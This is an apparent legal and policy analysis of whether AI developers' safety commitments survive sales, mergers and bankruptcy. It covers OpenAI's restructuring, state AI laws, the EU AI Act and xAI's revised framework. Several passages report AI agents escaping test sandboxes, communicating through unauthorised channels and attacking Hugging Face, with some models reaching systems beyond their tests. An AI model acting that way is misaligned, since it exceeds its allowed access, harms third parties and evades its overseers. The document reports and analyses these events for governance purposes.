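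The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange it lost the profit caps and the exclusive right to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that the right to extra shares gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

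### What the memoranda require

Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI on nearly identical terms. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main safety provisions.

- **The mission-only rule.** The company's certificate of incorporation has to require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
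- **The power to halt a release.** The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to stopping the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions.
- **Separate directors.** The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Within a year the Foundation had to have at least one more director who served only on its own board.
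- **Control through shares.** The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them for as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N.

The company must also publish the 2018 charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain considers this a real improvement because it renews the promise to stop competing and assist another project. The group adds that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

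In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive set out five new principles (Altman 2026, *Our principles*), and by June OpenAI (2026) was saying that they guided its work. The charter stayed on its website with the clause unchanged. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it now regards the promise or would carry it out.

### Whether the memorandum would bind a successor

The California memorandum has no clause on successors. It covers the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, and one paragraph limits the terms to the named parties, mainly to keep the deal from affecting other lawsuits. The memorandum does regulate some of the events that could produce a successor.

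| Event | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control of the company | Required | Required |
| Change to the company's mission | Required | Required |
| Sale of material assets | Required | Only if control also changes |
| Licence of the technology to another company | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Departure of most of the staff | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

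The weights of OpenAI's main models would presumably count as material assets, so the company could not sell them without the Foundation's approval. But the attorney general would have no right to advance notice unless the sale also changed who controlled the company. A deal like Inflection's, described in the last two rows, could move OpenAI's technology and researchers elsewhere without clearly requiring either the Foundation's approval or notice to the attorney general.

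Even when notice is due, the attorney general cannot veto a transaction. He gets time to object, with experts paid for by the Foundation, but would have to go to court to stop it. The California memorandum names the Superior Court in San Francisco for this, whereas the Budapest Memorandum gave nobody the job of judging whether a signatory had kept its word. The California memorandum also has no expiry date, and neither party can end it alone.

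The mission-only safety rule is part of the company's certificate, so it would survive a sale of the shares, at least until the new owners amended the certificate. A buyer of only the weights would not be bound by it. The Foundation's rights to appoint directors and block amendments last only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board alone decides whether to give up those shares. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require notice, but the memorandum does not define "change of control".

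The memorandum also does not bind Microsoft, which has its own rights. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 deal Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. According to Not For Private Gain, the same deal ended the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights. Willison records that the rest of the AGI clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026. If the Safety and Security Committee halted a release, the order would bind OpenAI, but Microsoft's right to keep using technology it had already received would depend on its contract. Neither attorney general is a party to that contract.

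A stock market listing would change a developer's ownership more than any private sale. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In a review that September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contractual powers would continue after the listing.

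### The dispute over compliance in 2026

The same review assesses each commitment in turn and finds that OpenAI complied with the one on the power to halt a release. It bases this on Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by its co-founder Elon Musk, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Kolter also said that the committee's requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or why.

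The group rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the platform. About 1,200 AI agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber tests three days later.

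These facts are good evidence of poor safety decisions but weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule governs what directors may consider, and a director who considered only the mission could still have judged badly. Outsiders can't tell a breach from bad judgment without records of the directors' reasoning. In 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to demand such records for important safety decisions, but the memorandum does not require them.

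The committee may also have had no chance to act. Its best-known power is to halt a release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Its authority over safety practices also covers development, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the committee about the earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff to oversee the company.

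The OpenAI safety framework in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it described neither the division between the Foundation and the company nor the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI was supposed to review the framework at least once a year. In August it had promised an update and had slowed some of its training.

The review's complaint that the OpenAI Foundation still lacked its second separate director was out of date almost at once. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by a second group of critics, conceded that this met the requirement but called it the bare minimum, since the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit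 on both boards.

The *Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dropping references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. That alone would not breach the California memorandum, which preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate at the time.

OpenAI has answered criticism of its governance mostly through appointments and testimony. The Foundation presented Christiano's appointment as building on the commitments made to the attorneys general, whose involvement it said had strengthened the company's governance. OpenAI has also assigned the safety committee to oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring at the Musk trial, where he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is hard to reconcile with an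 agreement that gives the Foundation the final say on safety.

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted letters. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment, but its article *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) carried no reply.

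The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to any business, even one that has not signed a memorandum. The state would have to prove more to show a breach of the mission-only rule, because it would need evidence of what the directors had in mind. But the memorandum and the lawsuit both depend on an attorney general who can go to court. Nobody had comparable authority over Inflection when it stopped building the models its promises covered.

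## What the law requires when an AI developer is sold, merges or fails

OpenAI negotiated some of its obligations with two attorneys general. Most developers have no such agreement, so what happens to their commitments depends on ordinary company law, recent AI statutes and a few government powers to block a transfer. American company law matters most, because the seven companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023 are all American.

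### Mergers and sales of shares

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. When companies merge under Delaware law, the surviving company takes on all of their "debts, liabilities and duties", and anyone who could have enforced a duty against the old company can enforce it against the survivor. When a company's shares are sold, the company keeps its duties.

In many acquisitions, the buyer sets up a subsidiary and merges it into the developer, which survives as a company owned by the buyer. The developer keeps its duties, but the buyer does not take them on. If the buyer later moves the weights and staff to another of its companies, the developer may still have the duties but no longer have the models. American courts make a parent company answer for its subsidiary's obligations only in exceptional cases, usually where the parent has misused the subsidiary's separate existence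 to commit a fraud or injustice.

These rules work well for statutory duties, which the surviving company must perform, but much less well for voluntary commitments. The companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments made no contract with anyone who could sue, so a surviving company probably inherits no legal duty to keep them.

Voluntary promises can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2014, it warned Facebook that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after Facebook bought the company. The FTC might take the same view of a safety promise that customers had relied on. But a successor could probably protect itself by announcing that it no longer followed the promise.

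Negligence law could also hold a successor to safety standards. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts ask what precautions were reasonable and not only what was customary. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. On this argument, a court could measure a successor against good industry practice even if the successor had promised nothing. However, the duty would be the successor's own rather than one inherited from the original developer, and courts usually apply negligence law only after someone has suffered harm.

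### Sales of assets

A company that buys another's assets normally takes none of its liabilities. American courts recognise four exceptions.

- **Assumption.** The buyer agreed to take on the liability, either in the contract or by its conduct.
- **De facto merger.** The deal had the effect of a merger. Courts look for the same shareholders, staff and business, and for a seller that dissolves soon afterwards.
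- **Mere continuation.** The buyer is the old company in a new form, typically with the same owners and directors.
- **Fraud.** The parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's liabilities.

Only the first is much use for a voluntary safety commitment. A seller can insist that the buyer adopt its safety framework, and can also give a third party the right to enforce that term. Without such a party, only the seller can sue, and it may soon have no staff or no reason to do so.

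The other exceptions are hard to meet. A buyer that pays cash usually avoids a de facto merger, because the seller's shareholders do not become shareholders of the buyer. Licence-and-hire deals are even less likely to qualify, because the original developer survives and keeps its models. Courts created these exceptions mainly for creditors and injured people who wanted money. A claimant who proves a de facto merger can recover from the buyer for what the seller did, but it is much less clear that a court would order the buyer to keep testing models as the seller had promised.

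### Sales in bankruptcy

Under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a court can approve a sale of a bankrupt company's property "free and clear" of other parties' interests in it. Courts have read this broadly. American Airlines bought the assets of Trans World Airlines in 2001 free of employees' discrimination claims, and a federal appeals court upheld this in 2003. Buyers pay more for assets without old claims attached, which leaves more money for creditors.

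A sale order cannot bind people who had no proper notice of it. In 2016 another appeals court let some car owners pursue claims over faulty ignition switches against the new General Motors, which had bought the old company's business in bankruptcy in 2009. The old company knew of the defect but had not told the owners that the sale could extinguish their claims. When a developer has made a promise to the general public, it is hard to see who would be entitled to notice that a sale could extinguish it.

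A bankrupt company can reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, leaving the other party with a claim for damages that may be worth little. But a company that holds a licence to the bankrupt company's intellectual property can generally choose to keep it. A cloud company licensed to run a failed developer's models might therefore keep running them after the developer had rejected its own contractual promises about their security.

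Whoever manages a bankrupt company's property must still obey state law. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a waste-oil company whose trustee had abandoned a contaminated site because it was worth less than the clean-up would cost. The court held that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. Frozen weights that nobody wants to buy raise a similar problem, because storing them securely costs money. The decision would help prevent their abandonment only if a state law of this kind imposed a duty on whoever held them.

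| Event | Voluntary promise to the public | Duty under a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Probably nothing for the survivor to inherit | Passes to the survivor |
| Sale of shares | Stays with the company, whose new owners can drop it | Stays with the company |
| Sale of assets | Stays with the seller unless the buyer adopts it | Binds the buyer only if the statute covers the buyer |
| Bankruptcy sale | As in a sale of assets, and the court can bar old claims | As in a sale of assets, though the court can bar claims over past violations |

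After a sale of assets, then, a great deal depends on whom the AI statutes cover.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

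The law has no provision for a change of owner. Its duties would presumably pass to the survivor of a merger, but a company that bought the weights and trained nothing would not fit the definition of a frontier developer. It is less clear whether a buyer that trained the model further would fit. The law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, which suggests that even modest extra training could bring a buyer within the definition. But it also refers to computing power that "the person has used", and the buyer did not carry out the original run, so that run might not count.

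Because the revenue test counts a parent company's revenue, a small frontier developer can become a large one when a rich company buys it. A failing developer whose revenue falls below $500 million will drop out of the large category the following year and no longer have to maintain a framework, even though its weights are as capable as before.

Even where the duty to have a framework passes to a successor, the successor could replace a strict framework with a weaker one. A large developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

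The main provision on stored weights requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. This does not cover a sale by the owner, because the owner has authorised the transfer. The other duties mostly concern models in use. Developers must publish transparency reports when they deploy a model, and large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. No one has to list the models in storage. A developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or another harm listed in the law.

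A sale might count as deployment, because the law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. In that case, the seller of an unreleased model would have to publish a transparency report by the time of the sale. But the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a buyer who planned to continue training could try to rely on that exclusion.

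Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last week of the session, legislators had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited certain reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm. California has since returned to some of these measures. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. By the end of that month, the state had also enacted a framework for independent verification of AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

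### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a succession rule in June 2025 and then repealed it before it took effect. The rule was part of the definition of a large developer in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). If a developer had transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient would have become the large developer and taken over all the responsibilities under the act.

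This provision would have covered a buyer that had never trained a model. One weakness was that a seller who kept any right in the model would have remained the responsible developer, even if the buyer had the only copy. A licence like the one Microsoft took from Inflection would not have triggered the provision.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final signature to 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole text with one modelled closely on SB 53 and dropped the transfer rule. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, again defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

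Legislators removed another provision that mattered for frozen weights. The 2025 text treated the theft, inadvertent release or escape of weights as a reportable incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The current text uses California's narrower definition. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

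The amended act replaces the transfer rule with a disclosure requirement that California lacks. A large frontier developer must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

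New York will therefore learn of some sales that California may not hear about. But the act does not specify whether the developer must renew its statement before or after the sale, and it does not list the buyer's name among the statement's required contents. The office cannot refuse the transfer, but it can decide what information the statement must contain and adopt further reporting rules, so it could require the buyer's name without new legislation. It probably could not extend the definition of "frontier developer" to cover a buyer, because the legislature wrote that definition.

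One penalty clause may apply more widely. It sets a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure. A buyer could dispute the fine because the act does not define a large frontier model and requires only large frontier developers to file disclosures. The clause would not cover a buyer that only stored the weights.

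New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration has opened, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on a "provider", a company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

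A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens as a rule of thumb when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. It is less clear whether a buyer that offers the model unchanged becomes a provider, since it neither developed nor commissioned the model.

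The Act has a better rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The first provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information. The article has no such rule for general-purpose models.

Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, quality-management records and other papers available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The article's second paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18*, requires each member state to decide how the papers will remain available if the provider, or its representative in that state, "goes bankrupt or ceases its activity" within those ten years. The rule does not cover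 the model's weights. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act to address what the amending regulation calls "certain implementation challenges".

The strongest provision on frozen weights is in a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission offers the code's safety and security chapter to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, as a way to demonstrate compliance. In Commitment 6, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories agree to protect their models "along the entire model lifecycle". They must keep protecting a model, even after retiring it, until they publish its weights or securely delete them.

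The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, because a thief could download the better model instead, but it means that an archived model will lose protection as published models improve. The commitment also binds only the signatory and has no clause for a company that acquires the signatory's weights.

| Situation | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and code |
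|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer acquires weights and trains nothing | Buyer not covered as a developer | Buyer not covered as a developer, but the seller must renew its disclosure | Unclear for general-purpose models |
| Weights in storage | Large developer's framework must cover their security | Same | Signatories must protect them until publication or deletion, with an exemption for less capable models |
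| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Usually no report | Usually no report | Signatories must report serious breaches |
| The developer fails | No provision | No provision | Member states must keep documents on high-risk systems available |

### Government powers over a transfer

Governments can sometimes block or undo a transfer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell the business. In 2019 the committee pressed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had begun buying in 2016. The committee has no authority over a sale between American-owned companies.

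The British government can block deals for assets and intellectual property as well as whole businesses. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The same power could apply to a licence of model weights, which merger rules may not cover.

Export controls deal with the weights more directly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it announced the rule's repeal in May, days before companies had to comply. On 12 June 2026 the department told one developer, Anthropic, that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic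 could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

It is unclear whether remote access to a model counts as an export, but sending the weights to a foreign buyer much more clearly does. A similar order could therefore stop a bankrupt developer from selling to the highest foreign bidder, provided officials knew which models it had stored. It would not prevent a sale to a careless American buyer.

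Competition authorities review large mergers whatever the buyer's nationality, but they assess whether a deal would reduce competition. They could therefore approve a buyer with no safety framework, and might object to the most careful buyer if it was already dominant. American law is also somewhat more lenient when the company being bought would otherwise fail. Companies usually do not have to notify American authorities of a non-exclusive licence, the kind that Inflection and Character.AI both granted.

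### The sale of 23andMe's genetic data

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in Missouri on 23 March 2025. It held genetic data on about 15 million people, who had provided it under the company's privacy promises. Like model weights, the data was valuable, easy to copy and dangerous if misused.

US bankruptcy law has a procedure for sales that would break a company's privacy promises. In 2000 Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Congress responded in 2005 with a rule for companies whose privacy policies forbid them to transfer personal information. A bankruptcy court can approve a sale that breaks such a policy only after an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise it. The ombudsman examines the effect on customers' privacy and possible alternatives, but cannot block the sale.

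23andMe's privacy statement allowed a transfer of data in bankruptcy and said that the statement would still apply to the data afterwards. Several states asked for an ombudsman anyway, the company agreed, and the court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also wrote that any buyer should be bound by the company's promises.

The drug company Regeneron won the first auction in May with a bid of $256 million. The court allowed another round, and TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won it with $305 million. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia had sued to stop the company from selling the data without each customer's express consent. Richards's report also favoured asking customers for separate consent.

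TTAM offered a set of binding conditions instead:

- It would follow 23andMe's existing privacy policies, and customers could always delete their data or withdraw from research.
- It would email customers before the sale closed and explain how to delete their data.
- It would set up a consumer privacy advisory board within 90 days.
- It would not transfer the genetic data in a later bankruptcy or change of control unless the recipient adopted the same policies.

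Most of the states dropped their objections, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. The court approved the sale on 27 June. The company had arranged to move its business into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary's shares to TTAM. The judge accepted that this was a change of owner and not a disclosure of data to an outsider. Such a disclosure would have required consent under some states' genetic-privacy laws. The sale closed on 14 July.

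The fourth condition is the most useful precedent for model weights, because it binds the next owner as well as the first buyer. The conditions were possible because the court controlled the sale, lawyers for the states took part and one bidder cared about its reputation with customers. None of this would be certain in an AI developer's bankruptcy. The ombudsman rule applies to personal information, so it might cover a chatbot company's records of user conversations, but a promise about model safety would not trigger it.

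Customers of 23andMe could also keep their data out of the sale by asking the company to delete it, and by June about 1.9 million had done so. Nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable right over its weights.

### The transfer of nuclear licences

American law, by contrast, bars the transfer of a nuclear power station's licence without the regulator's written consent. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies this rule to transfers made "either voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly". The regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), must first find that the transfer complies with the Act. The words "directly or indirectly" extend the rule to a sale of the licence holder's parent company, so a buyer can't avoid review by buying shares instead of the plant.

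An applicant must show that the new owner has the technical skill and money to run the plant safely, and that funds will be available to dismantle it at the end of its life. Kierans and colleagues add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they fail to take adequate security measures, which gives a new owner a financial reason to continue its predecessor's precautions.

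Other rules cover insolvency. A licence holder must notify the NRC in writing as soon as it files for bankruptcy or someone files a bankruptcy petition against it. Lenders may take a mortgage over a nuclear plant, but they can't take possession without the NRC's consent. A lender that accepts an AI developer's model weights as security for a loan faces no equivalent restriction.

After a reactor shuts down, its owner also still needs the licence to possess the site and the spent fuel, until the NRC formally ends it. The Vermont Yankee reactor stopped operating in December 2014, but its owner, Entergy, still needed the NRC's approval to sell it to NorthStar, a dismantling company. The NRC gave that approval in October 2018. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a model's weights for as long as anyone held them, even if nobody was running the model.

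The system has worked in a large bankruptcy. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned reactors at three sites in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed for bankruptcy in March 2018. In April 2019 it applied to transfer the licences to the reorganised company, and the NRC consented that December after a review of about seven months. The reactors kept earning money during the review. An AI developer that had lost its customers and could no longer pay its security staff might not last that long, so under a consent rule for weights, someone would also have to pay to guard them while the regulator decided.

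## What happened to xAI's commitments when SpaceX absorbed it in 2026

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies. American law has no licence for model weights, so SpaceX needed nothing like the NRC's consent. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and, unlike Inflection, had already published a safety framework before the sale. A new framework took effect five months after the sale, so xAI's promises before and after it can be compared.

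### The purchase and the companies involved

xAI had bought the social network X, another Musk company, in March 2025 for $33 billion in shares, according to Fortune (2026). A parent company, X.AI Holdings, then owned both businesses. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes that parent as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue. Regulators were also paying it more attention because its chatbot had spread sexualised images.

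Nevada records show that the sale closed on 2 February and list SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings, according to B2B News' *SpaceX absorbs xAI before IPO* (2026). A managing member is an owner that runs a limited liability company. X.AI Holdings therefore survived as a subsidiary, and, as in any sale of shares, the duties would have stayed with the companies SpaceX bought.

Musk said in May that xAI would stop existing as a separate company. The AI business became known as SpaceXAI, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) was using that name by September. What happens to xAI's duties depends on how SpaceX ends the company. If xAI merges into SpaceX, SpaceX takes on the duties. If SpaceX moves the weights and staff to another subsidiary and then winds xAI up, the duties stay with xAI, which will have neither and will soon cease to exist.

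SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the registration document for its sale of shares to the public, treats AI as one of three business segments, alongside space and connectivity. A segment is an accounting category that can't own weights or owe anyone a duty, so both must fall to a company or companies within the group. The safety framework that took effect on 30 June names xAI LLC as the company making the promises, which is good evidence that xAI LLC still existed several weeks after Musk's statement. The framework doesn't establish which company owns the Grok weights. If SpaceX or another subsidiary owns them, xAI LLC may have no models of its own.

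SpaceX gained control of any unpublished weights xAI still had, for older models as well as the current one. A data disclosure attached to xAI's December 2025 framework lists eight Grok models that began training between August 2023 and May 2025. xAI had published the weights of the first, Grok 1, so anyone can run that model.

SpaceX first offered shares to the public in its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated 3 June, which lists 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each, or about $75 billion. Such a sale changes who owns SpaceX but not which of its subsidiaries owes a particular duty.

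### The two numeric limits

xAI last updated its old framework on 30 December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. In it, xAI (2025) set two numeric conditions for deploying a model.

The first concerned biological and chemical weapons. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to write a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The framework also listed steps towards a weapon that Grok should not help with in detail, such as planning an attack, getting around supply controls and growing pathogens in animal cells. Filters checked users' conversations for these topics and, when they detected one, replaced the answer with a short refusal.

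For the second condition, xAI required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer when asked a question neutrally with its answer when pressured to lie.

Neither limit was strict. A model could have answered 4 in 100 restricted weapons questions and lied in 49 of 100 MASK cases and still met both limits. The framework also allowed xAI to release a model whose expected benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had identified. But the limits were definite enough for outsiders to hold xAI to them. Anyone with access to Grok could run MASK and compare the result with the promise. The biology limit was harder to check because the questions were internal.

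The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither figure. In it, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and says this decision will reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for going ahead | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered, and a dishonesty rate under 1 in 2 | Risks judged acceptable, with no figures |
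| Decisions covered | Mainly deployment | Development, release and use |
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Safety tests | Six, five of them with published names | None named |
| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year |
| Attackers considered in protecting weights | Non-state actors | Non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors |
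| Serious incidents | xAI may notify law enforcement | xAI will send the authorities a report where the law requires one |

### What the new framework added

Harmful manipulation, a new risk domain, covers models that are good at influencing people and that someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. xAI took the term and much of the new procedure from the safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice. For each risk, xAI now commits to gather outside information such as incident data and expert opinion, test the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. A serious incident or an updated model can trigger another evaluation between the annual ones.

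In December, xAI reported that its models were less capable than a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests. The June text says that frontier models in general can already give attackers meaningful help. It adds tests of hacking ability, tests of safeguards against known and unpublished attacks, and monitoring of models in use.

The change in xAI's security commitments is harder to judge. In December, xAI said its precautions were already "sufficient" to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. In June, it promised to keep a written goal naming the attackers, including states, that its precautions are designed to resist. The new aim is more ambitious, but xAI no longer claims to have reached a particular level of protection. In both versions, xAI promises to encrypt the weights, limit staff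 access and monitor for unauthorised transfers in real time.

The June text is also less specific about who helps xAI. The December version credited SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation RAND and a biotechnology research consortium with helping to identify the dangerous steps. It also described continuing work with governments, testing firms and academics to find where safeguards could best stop an attacker, whereas the matching sentence in June mentions only xAI.

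### Why the framework changed

EU law is a better explanation than the takeover for most of the additions in the new framework. The takeover came first, but that is weak evidence that SpaceX caused the changes. xAI had signed the code's safety and security chapter in the summer of 2025, well before SpaceX bought it, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about a month after the new text took effect. In this respect, xAI continued to act on an earlier commitment after its ownership changed.

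EU law is a weaker explanation for the missing figures, because the code calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. The June framework mentions such tiers but includes none. xAI may have given regulators a fuller version that defines them, since the code allows companies to publish only a summary. The share offering may also have encouraged caution, because investors can sue a company over specific statements that turn out to be false. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

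In December, xAI twice said it planned to add more numeric thresholds. The June text gives only a general reason for change, which is that xAI may revise its approach as it learns more. The missing figures also weaken xAI's Seoul commitment to stay within its own risk thresholds, because outsiders can no longer tell from the framework what those thresholds are.

xAI could have made all these changes without being sold, since SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks. The sale did make it less likely that xAI would escape the duty to have a framework, because SpaceX's billions in revenue now count towards the law's revenue test. California can therefore expect xAI to keep publishing frameworks, but the law leaves xAI to choose most of what they promise.

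### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. The two-page document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. The company signatories were Musk, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

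webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
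2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording about break-ins to that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which models reached systems outside their tests. Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's technology but did not sign, so OpenAI's auditor could approve OpenAI's controls without looking at how Microsoft uses that technology.

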